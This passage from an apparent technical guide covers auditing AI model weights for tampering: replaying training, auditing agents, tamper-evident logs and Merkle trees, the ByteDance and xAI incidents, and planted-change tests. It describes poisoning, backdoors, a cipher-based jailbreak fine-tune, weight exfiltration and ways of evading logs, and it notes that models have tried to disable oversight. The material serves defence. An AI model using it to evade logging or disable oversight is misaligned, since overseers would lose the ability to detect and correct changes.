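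An adapter can leave a particularly clear trace. Suppose an adapter of rank 16 changed 160 of R's matrices. Each 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of differences should be close to the product of an 8,192 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 8,192 matrix. The auditor can test this with *singular value decomposition*, a calculation that splits a matrix into components ordered by size. The first 16 components should be large, followed by a sharp drop. The drop will be less clear if many of the adapter's changes were small enough to be erased by rounding to two bytes.

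These patterns don't show what the change does. A merged adapter that teaches R to answer refund questions produces much the same patterns as one that teaches it to favour a politician.

Subtracting the last trusted checkpoint from the flagged one is less useful when the model is still in training, because the two should differ anyway. The auditor needs to know whether the recorded training would have produced that particular difference.

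### Replaying part of a training run

One way to find out is to load the earlier checkpoint, repeat the recorded training and compare the result with the later checkpoint. Shavit made this part of his 2023 proposal for monitoring large training runs. He adapted a 2021 method called *proof-of-learning*, in which a verifier chooses pairs of checkpoints *k* steps apart and retrains only those segments. The verifier accepts a segment if

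‖*W′* − *W*‖ < *ε*

where *W* is the recorded later checkpoint, *W′* is the replayed one, and the double bars mean the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights. The limit *ε* allows for harmless differences between runs.

Shavit gave several reasons not to repeat the whole run. It would take as much computation as the original, hardware noise would make the two runs diverge, and developers wouldn't want to reveal their data. A dishonest developer might also invent a false history that led to the same weights, and by 2023 other researchers had published fake records that passed the original check. Shavit suggested making developers commit to their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know the resulting weights. He left a provably secure method as an open problem.

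An auditor inside the company can usually see the data, so secrecy is less of an obstacle. The auditor still needs a complete record. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, list what a checkpoint must contain to restart training exactly:

- the weights being trained
- the optimiser's two running averages and its step counter
- the position in the learning-rate schedule
- the state of the random number generator
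- the position in the dataset

The auditor also needs the original model, the data batches, the code and the settings. M's training state takes up 448 gigabytes at 14 bytes per parameter, seven times the size of the weights. A developer that keeps only the weights to save space can't replay the segment.

Replay is practical for a fine-tune. Job 48213 saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes on 64 accelerators, so repeating one interval takes 32 accelerator-hours, and repeating the whole job takes 133. In the training run that Lablup studied, repeating a typical interval of 2 hours 13 minutes on 480 accelerators would take about 1,060 accelerator-hours, and there were over 500 checkpoints. An auditor could replay a few of those intervals, but realistically not all of them.

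It matters a great deal which ones the auditor chooses. If *k* of a run's *N* steps are false and the auditor checks *s* steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. Xia and colleagues calculate that checking 10 of 200 steps gives a 5% chance of picking a single false step and a 41% chance if there are ten.

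Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching altered steps by checking steps with unusual losses or unusually large or small weight changes more often. In 200-step runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, 9 of 15 steps with a secretly raised learning rate were among the most unusual 15%, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates was. On a smaller model, this selection cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with raised learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. They used their knowledge of the planted faults to set the number of checks, which a real auditor couldn't do.

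They also ran a complete audit of a 100-step fine-tune with three planted faults. The verifier had ten random steps to check and rejected the eighth, where the recorded size of the weight change was zero but the replay produced 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

The auditor should start by replaying the segments that look suspicious in the logs, such as one with a late checkpoint or a restart under different settings. A binary search through the checkpoints won't find the altered step. If someone changes the weights at step 1,000, every later step can still be calculated correctly from the changed weights, so replaying step 5,000 would give a perfect match.

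### Why honest runs give different weights

Computers round numbers after almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In four-byte arithmetic, 100 million minus 100 million plus 1 is 1. If the computer first adds the 1 to minus 100 million, rounding removes the 1 and the total is 0. Accelerators split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary between chip models and even between runs. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a calculation that produces 0 on NVIDIA's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100.

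Small differences grow over a long training run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes attempts to reproduce a released model of 150 million parameters with its original seed. Two of the new runs differed from each other about as much as one of them differed from the released model. An auditor would therefore learn very little from comparing final weights after a full rerun.

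For short segments, the auditor can measure the normal noise. *SciCheck* (2026) calculates the error of a replay as

*e* = ‖*ŵ* − *w′*‖ / ‖*ŵ* − *w*‖

where *w* is the starting checkpoint, *w′* is the recorded end and *ŵ* is the replayed end. This compares the mismatch with the distance that the weights moved. The verifier replays some of their own honest segments, takes the largest error and multiplies it by a safety margin to get the tolerance.

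If the largest honest error is 0.4% and the margin is a factor of three, the tolerance is 1.2%. An insider whose interference shifts the result by 1% of the segment's movement will pass, and could do the same in each later segment.

Deterministic training removes the need for a tolerance by fixing the order of every calculation. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and reproduced every bit. The recording system added between 13.4% and 49.9% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model, with larger increases for longer texts. Almost all of the added time came from the deterministic calculations, not from hashing or saving records. *DASH* (2026) reports a speed loss of up to 37.9% from one common deterministic attention program and describes scheduling methods that recover part of it.

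At the low end of Xia and colleagues' range, job 48213 would need 151 accelerator-hours instead of 133, which is within AW-310's limit of 160. At the high end it would need 199, so Brandt would have to approve a higher limit. The extra accelerator time still seems worth using for any fine-tune that might reach customers. But Xia and colleagues' replays need the same type of accelerator and the same software as the original run, so the developer has to keep both available.

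The company Gensyn has removed the hardware restriction. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters with software that gives identical results on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. They published the data, a hash of every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a step on one machine. But training was much slower, and standard software would have been about five times as fast on the same 48 accelerators.

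Replay can expose undisclosed training data, but a person still has to recognise what is wrong with the disclosed data. Job 48213 would replay perfectly with Osei's poisoned conversations, because the record lists them as its training data. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that replay lets an auditor be certain which biases the model may contain.

### Checking one training step at a time

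*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that takes less compute, called *proof-of-training-steps*. The auditor and the trainer start from the same checkpoint. The trainer performs one step and reports the new weights and the data used. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the model's last layer, or its last few, and compares those weights with the trainer's. The threshold for an acceptable difference is based on how much honest runs differ from each other.

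Freezing the earlier layers saves time because most of the work in a training step is calculating how to change the weights. The check was up to three times as fast as the training step. The auditor can also run the check during training, before the trainer runs thousands more steps after a bad one.

Seddik and colleagues tested four small models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, with a trainer who claimed to have used clean data but had poisoned part of the batch. In three of the models, checking the last layer alone showed a clear difference when 10% of the batch was poisoned. In the fourth, a Llama model, the difference was clear only at 50%, although checking a few more layers helped. When the trainer secretly ran three extra poisoned steps, the difference was more than three times as large.

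Lamerton and Roger planted a secret loyalty in a model by poisoning about 3% of its training data, well below the lowest share in these tests. The method also needs identical hardware, is less accurate when the auditor checks several steps together, and doesn't suit ordinary adapters, which leave the last layer unchanged. Like a full replay, it can't expose poisoned data that the trainer has declared.

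### Testing with an auditing agent

If the auditor has found a dataset and a file with unexplained changes, an AI agent can look for harm in both. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built one to check models that customers fine-tune through a developer's public service. The agent used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 and had access to the fine-tuning dataset and to the model before and after fine-tuning. It could read and summarise the data, question both models, run Python code and measure how many of 330 harmful requests a model answered. It could also adapt those requests to a suspected attack, for example by adding a trigger phrase. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

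The test set contained eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes. Each attack used data that passed ordinary content filters. In one attack, a model learned to answer harmful questions only in a cipher. The agent learned the cipher from three examples and asked the original and altered models how to make a bomb. The original gave a confused reply, and the altered one answered in cipher.

The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. With all the tools, it detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Here are the results for some of the combinations:

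| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Fixed set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Dataset | 23.1% |
| Dataset, questions and adapted requests | 47.7% |
| All tools except Python | 4.2% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The second-last row shows how easily these figures can change. Removing Python cut detection from 56.2% to 4.2%, but at a false positive rate of 5% both versions detected about 60%. Each combination had only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single false alarm, and one or two high scores can move the threshold a long way. Some of the false alarms were understandable, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A separate agent that reviewed ten audits of the same model did better, detecting 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, using only the dataset and questions.

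In the earlier illustration, an unexplained promotion had about a one in 40 chance of being an unauthorised change. If the agent's 56.2% detection rate and 1% false positive rate applied to that case, a positive result would raise the chance to nearly 60%, and a negative one would lower it to about 1%. The result would help the auditor decide where to spend time, but it wouldn't settle the case.

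If someone fine-tuned R on outside hardware, the auditor won't have the dataset, so the table's first two rows apply. Egler and colleagues tested attacks that made models comply with harmful requests. They didn't test a secret loyalty, which ordinary questions are even less likely to reveal. They expect methods that read the weights would improve detection.

A different behavioural test can show whether a serving machine is using the approved weights. The auditor sends the same prompts to the machine and a trusted copy, then compares the answers. This may detect a change made in memory, which a file hash would miss, but ordinary serving software can give slightly different results each time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. The software lowered throughput by about 61.5%, and later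 work reduced the loss to about 34%. Even with the larger loss, running a few test prompts on an isolated machine would take very little extra time.

### Restoring or retraining

R has a clean earlier version, so engineers can restore that version and confirm its hash on every serving machine. They should first replace the stolen or misused credentials, or the same person could overwrite R again the next night.

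If a poisoned dataset altered M version 4, restoring the approved file for version 4 won't help. The developer has to return to version 3, remove the poisoned data and repeat job 48213, which takes 133 accelerator-hours.

Undoing a change made during the original training can take far more computing time. In a run like Lablup's, if someone tampered with the data on day 40 and the developer noticed on day 55, repeating the last 15 days on 480 accelerators would take 172,800 accelerator-hours. Training the finished model further instead might appear to remove the unwanted behaviour but leave a backdoor in place. Seddik and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived safety training.

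Deciding how far back to restart training may be the hardest part. If the harmful behaviour is easy to trigger and persists once it appears, the auditor can test a checkpoint from the middle of the run, then one from the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ten tests are enough for 523 checkpoints. But the last checkpoint that passes isn't necessarily clean, because training may have used poisoned data for some time before the behaviour became visible. If the logs can date the data edit, the developer should restart from a checkpoint saved before it.

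### What ByteDance and xAI disclosed

In August 2024, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, dismissed an intern accused of interfering with its model training, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company confirmed the interference in a statement on 19 October. It said that the intern had disrupted a training task in his own team, which worked on commercial technology, and that the company's business was unaffected, as Lv reported in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. The company also said in the statement that online claims of over 8,000 affected accelerators and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated, according to TechNode.

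Those claims came from anonymous posts, some of which also said that the intern had used malware connected with Hugging Face. Lv distinguished this rumour from what the company had confirmed. The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) put the damage at $10 million.

ByteDance then sued the former intern in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The company alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, TechNode reported. The court agreed to hear the case, according to Chen in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. The suit was still pending on 4 December 2024, when Yicai published *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins global AI paper award*. It is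 unclear whether the court has since ruled.

ByteDance alleged specific months and a method, so it presumably had code histories or job records that pointed to the intern. It doesn't appear to have published them, or any comparison of checkpoints, so outsiders can't tell whether the tampering left altered weights in a model or only wasted computing time. Everything ByteDance has alleged fits what Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, rather than subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

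xAI was more specific about the unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt in May 2025, since it gave the time of the edit and named the control that had failed. An edit to a prompt is much easier to confirm than a change to weights, because anyone with both versions can read the difference, and engineers can restore the old text in minutes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

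The company doesn't appear to have named the person responsible or published the log entries that dated the edit. Outsiders can compare later versions of the prompts because the company decided to publish them, but they still have to trust that Grok receives the published text.

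## Protecting the logs from those they record

If the person who overwrote R at 02:14 also administered the system that stores the logs, they could have deleted the entry for the write, and it would have been missing from the auditor's list that morning. Log tampering is common in ordinary computer intrusions. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a finding that forensic analysts uncovered it in 72% of the attacks they investigated.

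An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's credentials, can switch off logging, delete or edit stored entries, or erase entries still held in a machine's memory. An AI agent with the same credentials can do the same, probably faster, and in experiments models have already tried to disable oversight.

Administrators can also make the machine write a false entry, which is harder to fix. For example, an administrator of machine 17 could modify its audit program so that a read of R's weights appears as a read of refunds-7. Copying, locking or hashing the entry afterwards only preserves the false version. The best protection is a second record from a system that the administrator doesn't control. If machine 17 fetched R from object storage, the storage service's log still shows that it fetched R. If it read a copy on its own disk, there may be no second record.

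### The first few milliseconds

Programs that record activity on a machine usually collect entries in memory and send them in batches. Ahmad and colleagues report that existing systems may wait tens of seconds before sending a batch, while an attacker who has gained full control can erase the unsent entries within a few hundred milliseconds. Sending each entry separately and pausing the program until the entry is safe would be too slow. A busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of entries a second, but a fast drive in their tests accepted only about 54,000 small blocks a second when they were sent one at a time.

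HardLog sends log entries to a small separate computer, built from $120 of parts and attached by a USB cable. This device only adds entries to the end of its log, except when a remote administrator sends a signed request to delete old ones. If the device fills up, the machine being logged pauses any program that would create another entry.

HardLog treats 11 types of operation as critical, such as starting a program or changing permissions, because attackers mostly use these to take control. The machine sends all waiting log entries to the device before it carries out a critical operation. Another 33 types, including reading and writing files, go ahead immediately, and their entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds.

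To test that limit, Ahmad and colleagues ran 12 threads that generated log entries as fast as they could, and repeated this 1,000 times. The longest delay was under 15 milliseconds with a one-megabyte buffer and 83 milliseconds with a ten-megabyte buffer. HardLog slowed ordinary programs by 6.3% on average. It took 5.9 milliseconds to save a full one-megabyte buffer, compared with 128 milliseconds for a commercial write-once USB drive.

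Fifteen milliseconds may still be long enough for an attack. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar tested published attacks on three recent Linux flaws, and all of them gained full control within that time. Their system, WinSeal, needs no special hardware and sends log entries over the network to a locked-down server. It kept the delay below ten milliseconds and slowed demanding test programs by 9.5%. A network interruption of even a fraction of a second lengthens the delay, so WinSeal can also number each entry and add a code that reveals later changes, which raises the slowdown to 15%.

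HardLog and WinSeal protect what the machine recorded before an attacker took control. Ahmad and colleagues disregard everything logged afterwards, because they can't trust it. Both systems therefore defend well against an outsider who breaks into a training machine, but poorly against the machine's own administrator, who has full control from the start.

### Separate accounts and write-once storage

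A developer can protect the logs from the training cluster's administrators by sending the logs to an account that other people run. The administrators should have no login to that account, and the people who run it should have no access to model files. The cloud service should deliver log entries straight to the account. If entries go to the training team's bucket first and a program copies them every night, an administrator has up to a day to delete an entry before it is copied.

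Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for training data, along with copies in several distant locations, and both measures suit logs equally well. The date is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance when the last model descended from a checkpoint will leave service. A developer could lock each entry for two years and extend the lock automatically while any descendant is in use. Some services have a looser setting that lets privileged accounts remove a lock, so the auditor should try to delete a test entry using the most powerful account available.

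Locks also preserve mistakes. If a program accidentally logs a password, nobody can remove it until the lock expires.

### Hash chains

Whoever runs the log account could still alter entries before the lock takes effect, or give the auditor an incomplete copy. A *tamper-evident log* lets an auditor detect this. The simplest kind is a hash chain, which calculates a new value for each entry:

*Cᵢ* = H(*Cᵢ₋₁* ‖ *Xᵢ*)

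Here *Xᵢ* is entry *i*, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Each value depends on all the entries so far, so changing entry 3 changes *C₃* and every value after it. An insider who controls the log could recalculate all of these values, so the developer has to regularly send the latest one to someone the insider can't influence.

Checking one old entry in a long hash chain takes a lot of data, because the auditor needs every step between that entry and the published value. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) puts this at about 800 megabytes for a random entry in a log of 80 million, which is eight days of entries at ten million reads a day. The paper presents a tree of hashes that reduces this to about three kilobytes.

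### A tree with four entries

Their design extends the *Merkle tree*. To build a Merkle tree, you hash each entry, join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair, repeating this until one value, the *root*, is left. Here are four invented entries from the night of the overwrite. Real hashes are too long to work with by hand, so each entry has a toy hash between 0 and 96.

| Entry | Event | Toy hash |
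|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:09, backup account reads M | 12 |
| 2 | 02:11, training job writes a checkpoint | 45 |
| 3 | 02:14, engineer's role overwrites R | 71 |
| 4 | 02:17, serving account reads R | 36 |

To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 10 and the right one by 3, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97:

- Entries 1 and 2: 10 × 12 + 3 × 45 = 255, remainder **61**
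- Entries 3 and 4: 10 × 71 + 3 × 36 = 818, remainder **42**
- Root: 10 × 61 + 3 × 42 = 736, remainder **57**

The developer signs the log's root hash, 57, and publishes it. An insider then edits entry 3 to name the backup account instead of the engineer's role, and the entry's hash becomes 20. The hashes of entries 3 and 4 now combine to 17, and the root becomes 79. Anyone who kept the published root can see that the log has changed.

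Because there are only 97 possible values, the insider could soon find a false entry that still gives 57. Nobody knows a practical way to find a false entry with the same SHA-256 hash as the real one. Crosby and Wallach also put a 0 in front of each entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes, which stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the auditor has entry 3 and the published root, 57. The log server supplies two more numbers: 36, for entry 4, and 61, for entries 1 and 2 together. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get 71, combines it with 36 to get 42, and combines 61 with 42 to get 57. The result matches, so entry 3 was in the log when the developer published the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries. Doubling the size of the log adds only one more number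 to the proof.

The proof doesn't show that entry 3 is true, or that the log contains everything that happened.

A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the developer had also published a root at 02:15, when there were only three entries. With 0 in the empty fourth place, entry 3 combines with it to give 31, and 61 combines with 31 to give 24. So the published roots are 24 and then 57. The log server supplies 61, 71 and 36, and the auditor calculates both roots from them:

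- Old root: 71 and 0 give 31, then 61 and 31 give 24.
- New root: 71 and 36 give 42, then 61 and 42 give 57.

Both calculations use 61 and 71, so the first three entries are the same in both logs. If the insider had edited entry 3 between the two publications, its new hash of 20 would give an old root of 46 instead of 24, and the server couldn't find numbers that fit both roots.

Crosby and Wallach call these membership and incremental proofs. The newer names appear in *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards.

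### Checking the published roots

Whoever controls a log server can keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. Each version will pass its own tests. Auditors therefore have to compare the roots they receive, or the developer has to publish every root in one place that all of them can see. The IETF's draft includes *cosigners*, separate services that sign their view of a log.

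Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is honest, and point out that a log is tamper-evident only if someone examines it. If the server's operator knows that nobody will check a particular root, they can change the entries behind it. The auditor doesn't have to check every root, but the operator must not be able to predict which ones the auditor will check.

A tree can reveal that an entry is missing without being able to restore it, so the developer still needs the separate copies.

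The tree can help the developer delete old entries. In Crosby and Wallach's design, each entry can carry a flag, and a hash that combines two others gets the flag if either of them has it. If the developer flags every write and promotion, it can later delete a block of routine reads, keep only the hash and flag at the top of that block, and prove that the block contained no flagged entries. The same method can prove that a list of all writes is complete. But the developer has to choose the flags before the log starts, and a program that writes a false entry can also give it the wrong flag.

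Speed shouldn't be an obstacle. Their 2009 prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. Ten million reads a day is an average of only 116 a second, although reads after a promotion arrive in bursts.

### A ledger of model checkpoints

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) suggests using a Merkle tree for the models themselves. The paper is mainly about detecting theft by an attacker who controls a serving machine and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to users. A separate trusted server regenerates a random sample of the answers and looks for any the model was unlikely to give. This works only if the trusted server has the right model and an accurate record of what the serving machine sent.

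They therefore propose a "model ledger" with one entry for each checkpoint, and an "inference ledger" with one for each exchange with a user. It would work like this for R:

1. When the developer approves a version of R, a trusted logging device signs its hash and adds it to the model ledger.
2. Before a serving machine loads R, it hashes the file and checks that the ledger contains the result.
3. Every system that has used the ledger keeps its own list of the hashes it has seen, and checks from time to time that they are all still there.

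A serving machine would detect that the file written at 02:14 wasn't in the ledger. To remove the approved version's hash undetected, an insider would also have to break into every system that has a record of it.

Rinberg and colleagues describe the proposal in a few paragraphs of an appendix and didn't build it. They state that it depends on correct logging. If an attacker can send an answer without logging it, or log a harmless answer in its place, the trusted server never checks the real answer. The model ledger has the same weakness, because a serving machine under an insider's control could report the approved file's hash and load a different file. Like other hash checks, the ledger also passes an altered model that someone got approved.

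### When entries are missing

An insider who deletes an entry may leave a gap that is evidence of the deletion. If each machine numbers its entries and the log server receives number 48,210 followed by 48,260, 49 entries are missing. WinSeal's codes depend on these numbers, so an auditor can still verify the entries after a gap. In some older systems, losing one entry made all later entries impossible to verify.

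If someone cuts off the end of a log, numbering the entries won't expose it, because there is no later entry to show the gap. The usual remedy is a *heartbeat*, an entry that every machine sends once a minute even if nothing has happened. If a machine sends nothing for five minutes, someone needs to find out why.

Changes to logging settings are harder to notice. If someone adds a filter that excludes R's folder, the service never creates the entries, so the numbers continue without a gap. The auditor can look for the change itself, which CloudTrail records by default as a management event. That record should go to the separate account and alert a person there immediately. The auditor can also automate the dummy-file test with a program that reads a dummy file in each protected folder every hour and checks that the read appears in the log.

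Most gaps in the logs will have innocent causes. If every interruption to Meta's Llama 3 training run had left a gap, there would have been about 2,800 a year. Ahmad and colleagues note that tamper-evident systems often raise false alarms after a crash, because the machine loses entries or their codes before it can save them. To tell outages from tampering, the auditor has to check what other systems recorded at the same time.

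| What the auditor finds | Signs of an outage | Signs of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sequence numbers | Many small gaps whenever the machine is overloaded | One gap around a write to a protected file |
| Silent machine | Neighbouring machines silent too; accelerators idle; entries arrive later | Accelerators busy; storage log still shows requests from the machine |
| Changed logging setting | Approved change that affects many folders | Change to one folder, reversed soon afterwards |
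| Fewer entries, but no gap | Fewer scheduled jobs | Same number of jobs; test reads missing |

Suppose machine 31 sends no log entries from 02:05 to 02:40. If it lost power, its accelerators should have been idle and it should have made no storage requests. If it only lost its connection to the log server, it should send the missing entries once the connection returns. If its accelerators were busy throughout and the entries never arrive, the auditor should find out who was logged in at 02:05.

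An insider can also cause an outage or wait for one. Whatever the cause, the auditor should hash every protected file that machine 31 could have written to and compare the results with the last hashes from before 02:05. This will reveal lasting changes, but not whether someone read a file, or loaded an altered model at 02:10 and removed it at 02:35.

### Senior staff who can authorise their own exceptions

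All these defences assume that somebody is outside the insider's control. This assumption may fail for an executive who can overrule both the storage and log teams. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to be greatest after a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, when a few executives might control a model far more capable than any other.

Splitting the administration helps somewhat. The log team could report to a different executive, and shortening a retention period or excluding a folder could require approval from both sides. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that dividing up knowledge of the data filters slows the work and gives power to the few people who understand the whole system, and a small log team could gain power in the same way. The arrangement also fails if the chief executive can overrule everyone.

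Banning executives from making exceptions probably wouldn't work, because companies sometimes need them in a hurry. It is more realistic to let them override a control but not hide that they did so. The system could send a record of each override, within seconds, to someone they can't dismiss, such as an external auditor. How much an outsider can do depends on what the developer is willing to share:

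| What the outsider receives | What the outsider can do | What the developer gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Signed roots | Detect changes to entries made before each root | Almost nothing |
| Encrypted copy of the log | Replace deleted entries, once someone supplies the key | How much activity there is |
| Readable log of writes, promotions and overrides | Look for unexplained events independently | Project names, release plans and staff activity |
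| Access to live systems and staff | Check that the log matches reality, and ask for reasons | All of this, and possibly the models themselves |

Publishing one 32-byte root a minute takes only 46 kilobytes a day, so there is little excuse for not doing it. An inclusion proof can leak a little more than a root because it contains the hash of a neighbouring entry, which an outsider could use to test guesses about that entry's contents. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

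Encrypted copies of the logs protect secrets well, but an executive could refuse to hand over the key. A third party should therefore hold the key, with written rules about when to release it.

Deciding whether to give the auditor readable logs is much harder. They would take up little storage, since the invented day's 6,000 writes would come to six megabytes at a kilobyte each. But a competitor or foreign intelligence service could learn a great deal from them, and the auditor's office may be easier to break into than the developer's. The logs also show when and where each employee works over several years. Replacing names with codes would protect staff from casual curiosity, but the auditor needs a way to find out who a code refers to when a write has no explanation. Privacy law may also require the developer to delete personal data that it has put in write-once storage. One solution is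 to encrypt each person's details with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted.

Requiring an external auditor to approve every promotion could delay an urgent safety fix until morning. Sending the auditor a record of each promotion as it happens adds almost no delay, but the auditor can then object only afterwards. It would be reasonable to require advance approval only for changes to the logging itself, which are rare and seldom urgent.

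An executive can also avoid the logs by having a new cluster built and never connecting it to the logging system. Checking for missing sequence numbers won't reveal the cluster, because it never sent an entry. An external auditor can look for unconnected clusters by comparing the machines that send heartbeats with the company's purchase records and electricity bills.

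## Judging whether an audit is adequate

If an audit reports no unauthorised changes for a year, either nobody made any or the audit missed them. Its reports look the same in both cases, so an *assessor* (someone outside the audit team who has to decide how far to trust its work) needs other evidence.

### How much the audit covers

The assessor can start by looking for model files and clusters that the audit never examines. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry body for cloud security, tell auditors to compile a complete list of the models a company developed or modified from its registries and experiment trackers, then check that list against training job logs and deployment pipelines. If the pipelines released 412 model versions last year and the registry lists only 400, someone has to explain the other 12, which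 any coverage figure based on the registry alone would omit.

Two independent lists can also be used to estimate roughly how many files are missing from both. Suppose a storage scan finds 500 files of weights. Records from the scheduler and the serving machines refer to 400 files, and the scan found 380 of those, or 95%. If the scan found the same share of all files, there are about 500 / 0.95 = 526. The two lists together contain 520, so about six files are on neither. This assumes that a file missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. That is probably untrue of files someone has hidden, so the real number could be higher.

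An audit of clusters can cover a high percentage of a developer's accelerators and still leave a serious gap. If it covers 970 of 1,000 accelerators, the other 30 provide 720 accelerator-hours a day, enough for about 250 fine-tunes of R on 10 million tokens each. The assessor should therefore ask which clusters the audit leaves out and whether those clusters can read or write protected files.

The assessor can also work backwards from the models in use by picking ten serving machines at random, hashing the weights on each, and asking the audit team for the promotion, job and approval behind each file. If the team can't trace one of the files, the audit has a gap, whatever its coverage figure.

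### How much it explains, and how quickly

For the invented day, the auditor eventually explained 5,999 of 6,000 writes, or 99.98%. A developer could reach the same figure by accepting weaker explanations. To check for this, the assessor can test the matching program with false pairs, each linking a real write to an approved job that didn't produce it. Random pairs are too easy to reject, so the assessor should choose jobs that the same team ran on the same day. If the program accepts many of these pairs, the 99.98% is weak evidence that the writes were authorised. The assessor should also read a sample of the alerts that the auditor closed, and count the alerts still open after a month.

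More than a day can pass between an event and its alert. The invented audit covers one day at a time and runs early the next morning. Someone overwrote R at 02:14 on Tuesday. If the program ran at 06:00 on Wednesday and the auditor read the alert at 09:05, nearly 31 hours had passed since the overwrite. The serving account had read the new file at 02:17, three minutes after the overwrite.

Running the program every hour would cut the delay, but many log entries would still be missing and the auditor would get more false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to check writes to models in service every hour and everything else once a day. Even an hourly check would have been too late to stop the serving machines from loading the new R, so those machines still need the hash check before loading.

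A compulsory wait can give the audit time to finish. The fourth of RAND's (2024) five security levels for protecting model weights requires a wait, such as 24 hours, before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect, so that several people can see a malicious change and block it. A developer could make promotions wait too, but a 24-hour wait would be too short for an audit that takes 31 hours. The assessor should compare the wait with the slowest alerts, because a few may have taken days even if the average is short.

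### Planting harmless changes

The most direct test is to alter some models harmlessly and see whether the audit notices. Someone outside the audit team should make the changes without telling the auditors. The test could include:

- overwriting released weights with a copy that differs only in the header's free text
- fine-tuning a model on harmless data without approval
- promoting a file that has no training job in the developer's records
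- editing a system prompt without the usual review
- adding harmless, labelled conversations to a dataset after its approval

All of these tests should use a dummy service that looks real in the logs, so that no customer receives an altered model. The tester should also give a third person a sealed list of the planned changes, with file hashes and times. Otherwise an insider could pass off a real change as part of the test.

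Suppose the audit finds all 30 of 30 planted changes. If its true detection rate is *p* and each result is independent, the chance of finding all 30 is *p*³⁰. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* for which that chance is 5%:

*p*³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

If its detection rate were below about 90%, the audit would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. The table gives the bound for other results.

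| Changes planted | Changes found | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 30 | 90% |
| 30 | 29 | 85% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 299 | 99% |

The bound applies only to changes like those planted. If all 30 were overwrites with no training job, the result doesn't show whether the audit would catch a poisoned dataset inside an approved job. If the tester planted ten changes of each of three kinds, the bound for each kind is only 74%. The formula also requires the results to be independent, and they may not be. Thirty overwrites from one account on one afternoon are close to a single test, because one rule could catch them all.

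Some planted changes should be ones the audit will probably miss, such as harmless extra conversations that a tester adds to a dataset before anyone approves it. The assessor should report the results for these changes separately so that an overall score doesn't hide them.

Planting 299 changes a year would add less than one alert a day to the 15 that the auditor already reads. But real changes are so rare that almost every change the auditor found would be a test, and the auditor might start to assume they all were. Planting 30 a year is probably better, with the auditor investigating each one fully until the tester reveals that it was planted.

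RAND's third level requires independent layers of defence, and testers have to test each layer separately. A hash check on the serving machines will catch any overwrite of R's approved weights, so the hash alarm doesn't show whether log matching works. To test log matching separately, the tester can withhold the hash alarm from the auditor and see whether the auditor can detect the overwrite from the logs alone.

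RAND also recommends that an outside team get employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. At the fourth level, software inside the protected systems repeatedly tries to copy itself out. These exercises are meant to find ways to steal weights, so a developer would have to extend them to cover tampering.

### Decoy files

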